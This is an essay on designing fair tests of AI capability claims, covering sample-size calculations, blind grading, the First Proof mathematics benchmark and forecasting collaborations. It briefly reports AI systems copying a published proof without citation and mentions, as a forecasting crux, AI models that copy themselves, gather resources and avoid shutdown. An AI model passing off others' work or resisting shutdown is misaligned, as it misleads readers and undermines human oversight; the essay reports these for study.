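Readers can give more weight to forecasters who make their predictions easy to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" testable, and explained why the prediction would probably turn out wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed all ten of its author's predictions for the year and reported that one, about how well AI would play Pokémon, already seemed wrong. Cotra wrote within weeks that some forecasts from January had been much too conservative. Such forecasters may look less impressive than someone who mentions only successes, but readers can work out how often they are right.

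## Designing a test that both sides would accept

Marcus and Brundage wrote down their terms three years before the deadline, but they left the judges wide discretion over what counts as success. Opponents can reduce later disputes by agreeing on the whole test before anyone runs it.

### Six steps and what they cost

1. Agree on the exact claim, including the kind of task and the standard of success. This stops either side from moving the standard once it knows the result. The cost is that a precise claim is usually narrower than the one people care about.
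2. Draw the tasks at random from a defined pool, such as every assignment that a firm gave its junior staff last quarter. Neither side can then pick tasks that suit it. But someone has to persuade the firm to share its work, and the draw will include dull and badly described tasks.
3. Fix the model, harness, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule in advance, so that nobody can report the best of many settings. A poor choice may handicap the model, as the standard harness did in ARC-AGI-3.
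4. Mix the model's work with people's work on the same tasks, and have experts grade both without knowing which is which. This removes the graders' prejudices about AI and shows how often human work would pass. It is usually the most expensive step.
5. Publish every attempt, including failures and crashes, which removes reporting bias. Publishing also uses up the tasks, because later models may train on them.
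6. Have each side write down which results would change its mind. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but some people will refuse to take part.

Agreeing on a claim to test takes more work than it may seem. Tao gave a deliberately vague claim, that some AI tools will soon be able to do some research-level mathematics with some success rate, at some expense and with some human supervision. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but people start to disagree when they replace each "some" with a name or a number, and a test has to specify all of these.

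Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* that random sampling is practical even in research mathematics. They collected conjectures from recent papers, used language models to discard those that were not open, and drew 200 papers at random, then one conjecture from each. Drawing papers first kept authors who make many conjectures from dominating the sample. OpenAI's models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of the 200 conjectures.

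About 84% of those answers passed a check, which would make the success rate just over half. But the checker was another copy of the same model, and no expert graded the answers. Some counterexamples were trivial cases that the authors probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. The random draw was sound, but the real success rate is still unknown.

Disclosing the number of attempts can change a headline success rate a great deal. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*, the company had tried about 4,000, so the rate was 9%, well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to only 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372, or about 4% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues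 still found the results extremely impressive, but noted that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten problems.

### A worked design with 85 tasks

Suppose an enthusiast says that a particular agent can do 65% of the written work that accounting firms give to junior staff, and a sceptic says it can do no more than 50%. Ten firms supply every such assignment from the last quarter, along with the employees' finished work, and a computer picks 85 at random. The agent gets one attempt at each, with a $50 limit. Accountants from other firms grade the agent's work and the employees' work without knowing which is which. For each piece, they say whether they would send it to the client without changes.

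The number 85 comes from a standard formula:

tasks needed = (1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the sceptic's 50% and p₁ is the enthusiast's 65%. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, so if the true rate is 50%, the test will wrongly find a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the true rate is 65%. The result is (0.98 + 0.40)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 85.

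Before the test, the sceptic agrees to concede if the agent passes 52 or more tasks, and the enthusiast agrees to concede if it passes 46 or fewer.

| Tasks passed | Who concedes | Chance if the true rate is 50% | Chance if the true rate is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 or more | The sceptic | 2.5% | 80% |
| 47 to 51 | Nobody | 17% | 17% |
| 46 or fewer | The enthusiast | 81% | 2.5% |

A result of 52 or more is about 30 times as likely if the enthusiast is right as if the sceptic is, so it ought to change a reasonable sceptic's view considerably. Smaller disagreements need much larger tests. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 194 tasks, and telling 55% from 50% takes about 783.

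Epoch used 11 tasks, which is far too few for this dispute. The agent would have to pass at least 10 of them to rule out a success rate of 50% by the same standard, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would do that only 6% of the time. But 11 tasks can be enough to refute a more extreme claim. An agent that fails all 11 almost certainly doesn't have a 50% success rate, because the chance of that result would be 1 in 2,048. Even an agent with a 24% rate would fail all 11 only 5% of the time. An agent with a 10% rate would do so 31% of the time, so a rate of 10% remains quite possible. These figures assume that the tasks were drawn at random, and Epoch's were not.

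The employees' work is needed for comparison because human work doesn't always pass either. If the accountants approve only 68% of it, as METR's maintainers did with human code, an agent whose work passes 65% of the time is about as good as the staff. The two sides should therefore decide beforehand whether their claim is about meeting a fixed standard or matching people. Distinguishing a human pass rate of 65% from an AI pass rate of 50% would take about 170 pieces of work from each, if the staff and the agent did different tasks. It would take fewer if both did the same tasks and tended to fail the same ones.

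Grading would cost much more than running the agent. With two graders for each piece of work, the 85 tasks need 340 reviews. If each review takes an hour and an accountant charges $100 an hour, grading would cost $34,000, while running the agent would cost at most $4,250.

### First Proof: research questions with unpublished answers

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has come closer to this design than most tests of AI. In February 2026 the mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could try the questions for a week. Together, the AI systems solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, but the organisers found some of the AI answers nearly impossible to check.

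They also couldn't tell how much of the work people had done. The rules banned human mathematical help, but Scientific American reported that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues with AI. One question also turned out to have a partial proof online, which the mathematician Martin Hairer had overlooked on an archived copy of his own website, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

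The organisers tightened the rules for a second batch in June, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe in detail:

- Each contributor supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public, and wrote a statement of its difficulty in advance.
- The organisers ran the systems themselves, with one attempt, a 24-hour limit and no human help.
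- The systems could use only models available to the public, and the organisers published the answers, costs, logs and referees' reports.
- Thirty experts graded the 39 answers, which carried random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Each answer had two or three referees.
- An answer passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

In October the organisers tested five systems on ten new problems. At least one system passed on seven of the ten. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the scores of all five systems.

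| System | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness that calls several models | 6, with one run lost | 9 |
| OpenAI's best public model by itself | 5 | 7 |
| UCLA's harness | 5 | Not tested |
| Princeton's harness | 1 | Not tested |
| MerLean, an academic harness | Not tested | 4 |
| Siege, Anthropic's harness | Not tested | 3 |
| Humanize, built on an open-weight model | Not tested | 0 |

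The best answers were very good. For a problem about randomly fluctuating equations, ProofCouncil produced a proof that differed from the human one and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. At the other extreme, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempted proof of a geometry theorem relied on a result equivalent to the theorem itself, citing an earlier paper that contained no such result.

In June the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each got a passing grade on five problems, but the harness cost $4,799 and ChatGPT cost $117. Reporting a result without its cost could therefore make a system look far more or less practical than it is.

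### The disputes over grading

Reports of ProofCouncil's score in June differed after errors at OpenAI stopped it from answering one problem. *Nature* gave its score as 6, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system "six or seven". In October First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had answered two more problems and reached nine, which implies a score of seven in June. The organisers thought it would probably have solved the missing problem, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved it and ProofCouncil had done at least as well on all the others. That guess is reasonable, but they wouldn't have needed it if a rule about crashes had been agreed in advance.

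Plagiarism caused a more serious difficulty. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this. But under First Proof's rules, the worst rating a correct and comprehensible answer could receive was "minor revisions", so all three passed. In October the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

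Referees also disagreed about how to judge flawed proofs. The organisers told them to pass an answer with minor revisions if an expert could repair any gap so easily that nobody would need to check the repair. Even with this rule, the referees debated whether one of ProofCouncil's answers needed major revisions or should be rejected outright, though it would have failed either way.

The comparison with people was weaker than some of the coverage suggested. *Nature* reported the June results under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). But the human score was ten out of ten by design, because the organisers accepted only problems that people had already solved. Some contributors had needed a few hours and others several months, and no mathematician attempted all ten problems in 24 hours. The referees also knew that every answer came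 from an AI system, though not which one.

The choice of problems lowered the scores too. Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on several leading models, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers kept. Those models didn't include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which three of the four systems relied on. The scores therefore measure performance on problems that slightly weaker models had failed to solve, not on a random sample of research mathematics.

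In October an incorrect answer could score below zero, which gave systems a reason to decline problems they couldn't solve. Siege declined five and got three of the other five right. An enthusiast could report 60% of the problems it attempted and a sceptic 30% of all ten, and both would be correct. The first figure measures how far a user can trust the system's answers, and the second measures how many problems it can solve.

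First Proof described the October results as an improvement, but ten problems are too few to establish one. By Wilson's method, the 95% confidence interval is 24% to 76% for five passes out of ten, and 40% to 89% for seven. The October problems may also have been easier or harder than the earlier ones. Including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have helped to show which, but First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) did not do so. Other evidence makes it very likely that the newer model is better, but these scores add little to that evidence.

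Adamczewski and Bloom also object that First Proof's supply of problems is small, that the problems may not be hard enough for current systems, and that experts must repeat the grading for every new system. Their own benchmark uses Lean instead, but it excludes mathematics that is hard to state in Lean, and a model can fail because it can't formalise a correct argument. Each of the recent mathematical tests follows a different part of the procedure.

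| | First Proof, October | Jenne and colleagues | Adamczewski and Bloom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 problems submitted by mathematicians | 200 conjectures drawn at random | 68 problems chosen by one expert |
| Do we know that each has a solution? | Yes | No | No |
| Limit | 24 hours for each system | Up to three passes | $300 and 72 hours for each problem |
| Grader | Two or three experts | Another copy of the model | Lean |

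Combining the random draw with First Proof's referees would give a much better estimate of the success rate. But it would need at least 400 referees' reports for 200 answers, and First Proof had to bring together 30 experts to grade 39 answers.

### What two opposing camps agreed would count as evidence

In July 2025, one author of *AI 2027* and one of *AI as Normal Technology* attended a workshop where, with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed to find any. That November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what they agreed on instead. It is mostly a list of shared predictions, but it has consequences for what each side can cite as evidence:

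- High scores on existing benchmarks would not favour either side. Both thought AI might outscore the best human experts on all the main ones by 2027 or 2028.
- Failures at simple errands would not favour either side. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.
- Gradual adoption would not favour either side as long as nobody had built "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.
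- Strong AGI would count against the normal-technology view if someone developed and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote, in a passage the statement quotes, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* authors made no equally explicit concession. But they thought strong AGI was more likely than not to arrive within a decade, so ten years without it would count against their view.

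The two sides still disagreed about the value of some benchmarks. *AI 2027* treated tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how soon AI would automate that research, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought such tests measured real work poorly. The same score could therefore persuade one side but not the other, so both sides wanted new measures that would distinguish early between the two futures they predicted. They were working on these together when they published the statement.

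GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3 fits a prediction about benchmarks that both sides shared, so neither can claim it as a victory. They also agreed that AI would probably not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, but six months after that agreement, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Whether this counts as independent scientific discovery depends on what "independently" and "science" mean.

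All the authors had also thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's group now thinks AI may well beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor still think this very unlikely, the two sides have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025, and they will find out whether it happens in just over a year.

### Opponents who argued for 50 hours

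The Forecasting Research Institute has used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In one project it recruited 22 people with opposing views on the danger from AI. The worried group put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptical group at about 0.1%. The participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well, but their views hardly converged.

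The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They estimated how much each answer, due by 2030, would change their views. The answer to even the best question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

One crux was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question. A test that would be decisive if it went one way can still be a poor use of money if nobody on one side expects that result.

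These sceptics doubted that AI was dangerous, but both groups gave a chance of around 90% that it would surpass people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. They disagreed mainly about timing, so evidence from the next few years couldn't settle much. Disputes about what AI can do now are more promising, because the evidence can arrive while people still remember what they predicted.

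The institute has also announced a longitudinal panel of expert predictions about AI progress. Because the same people answer each time, the panel can show whether experts changed their minds after a surprising result. In a series of separate surveys, a shift in the answers could instead come from a change in who answered.

### Which disputes a test could settle

| Dispute | What would help to settle it |
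|---|---|
| **Within a year** | |
| Can a current agent meet an employer's standard on a certain kind of work? | A random sample of tasks with blind grading |
| Would maintainers merge code from the newest agents? | A repeat of METR's review that lets agents respond to comments |
| Do new models make people faster than older ones did? | METR's fixed-task trial, repeated on several tasks |
| How often does a chatbot make serious errors in ordinary use? | A random sample of conversations, which the company would have to supply |
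| **After years of economic data** | |
| Is AI raising productivity across the economy? | Output and hours in industries that use AI heavily and in those that don't |
| Is AI reducing jobs for young people? | Employment records that cover good and bad years for hiring |
| Is slow adoption holding back the benefits? | Whether firms keep gaining from the same model as they reorganise |
| **Only by agreeing on definitions or values** | |
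| Has AGI arrived? | A shared definition, after which a test may be possible |
| Is a proof valuable if it gives people no insight? | Nothing that a test could measure |
| Is a given error rate acceptable? | A judgement about who bears the cost of the errors |

People can turn a dispute about definitions into a question with a deadline by naming a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Bostrom's answer will settle the forecast, but someone who defines AGI differently will have no reason to accept it.

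Many disputes belong in more than one group. "AI will replace accountants" includes a claim about ability, which the 85-task design could test within months, and a claim about employment, which needs years of data. If clients want a person to take responsibility for the accounts, the dispute is also partly about values. Testing the claim about ability would still be worthwhile, because it would stop people from arguing about ability when they disagree about employment or values.

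### The objection that tests go out of date

Enthusiasts object that the results of a fixed test describe an old model by the time anyone reads them, as happened with METR's review of AI code. A good test can also become too easy. ProofCouncil solved nine of First Proof's ten problems in October, so a better system could solve only one more.

Organisers can address much of this by keeping the procedure and replacing the tasks. First Proof writes new problems for every batch and plans the next for January 2027. Jenne and colleagues add conjectures to their collection every week. Testing can be quick once the tasks and graders are ready. First Proof began running its systems on 2 October and published the results on 14 October, although finding and checking the problems had taken about two months.

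New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, but running an older model on both sets helps to correct for this. Suppose the older model passes 50% of the old tasks and 60% of the new ones, and its successor passes 75% of the new ones. The improvement is about 15 points, not the 25 found by comparing the successor's score on the new tasks with the older model's score on the old ones. This method works only while the older model is available, and companies often withdraw old models.

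The objection that tests miss new uses is harder to answer. A pool of last year's assignments leaves out work that nobody attempted before AI made it quick, such as the interactive charts researchers now build in an afternoon. A pool of requests people have sent to AI would include that work, but it would leave out tasks users have learned not to ask for because AI does them badly. So the first pool may be unfair to enthusiasts and the second to sceptics. Testers could draw from both pools and report a success rate for each, though they would have roughly twice as much to grade.

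Both sides could also agree to repeat the test when the next major model comes out. A sceptic would then have to stop citing the old failure if the new model passed, and an enthusiast couldn't dismiss a failure by predicting that the next model would pass.
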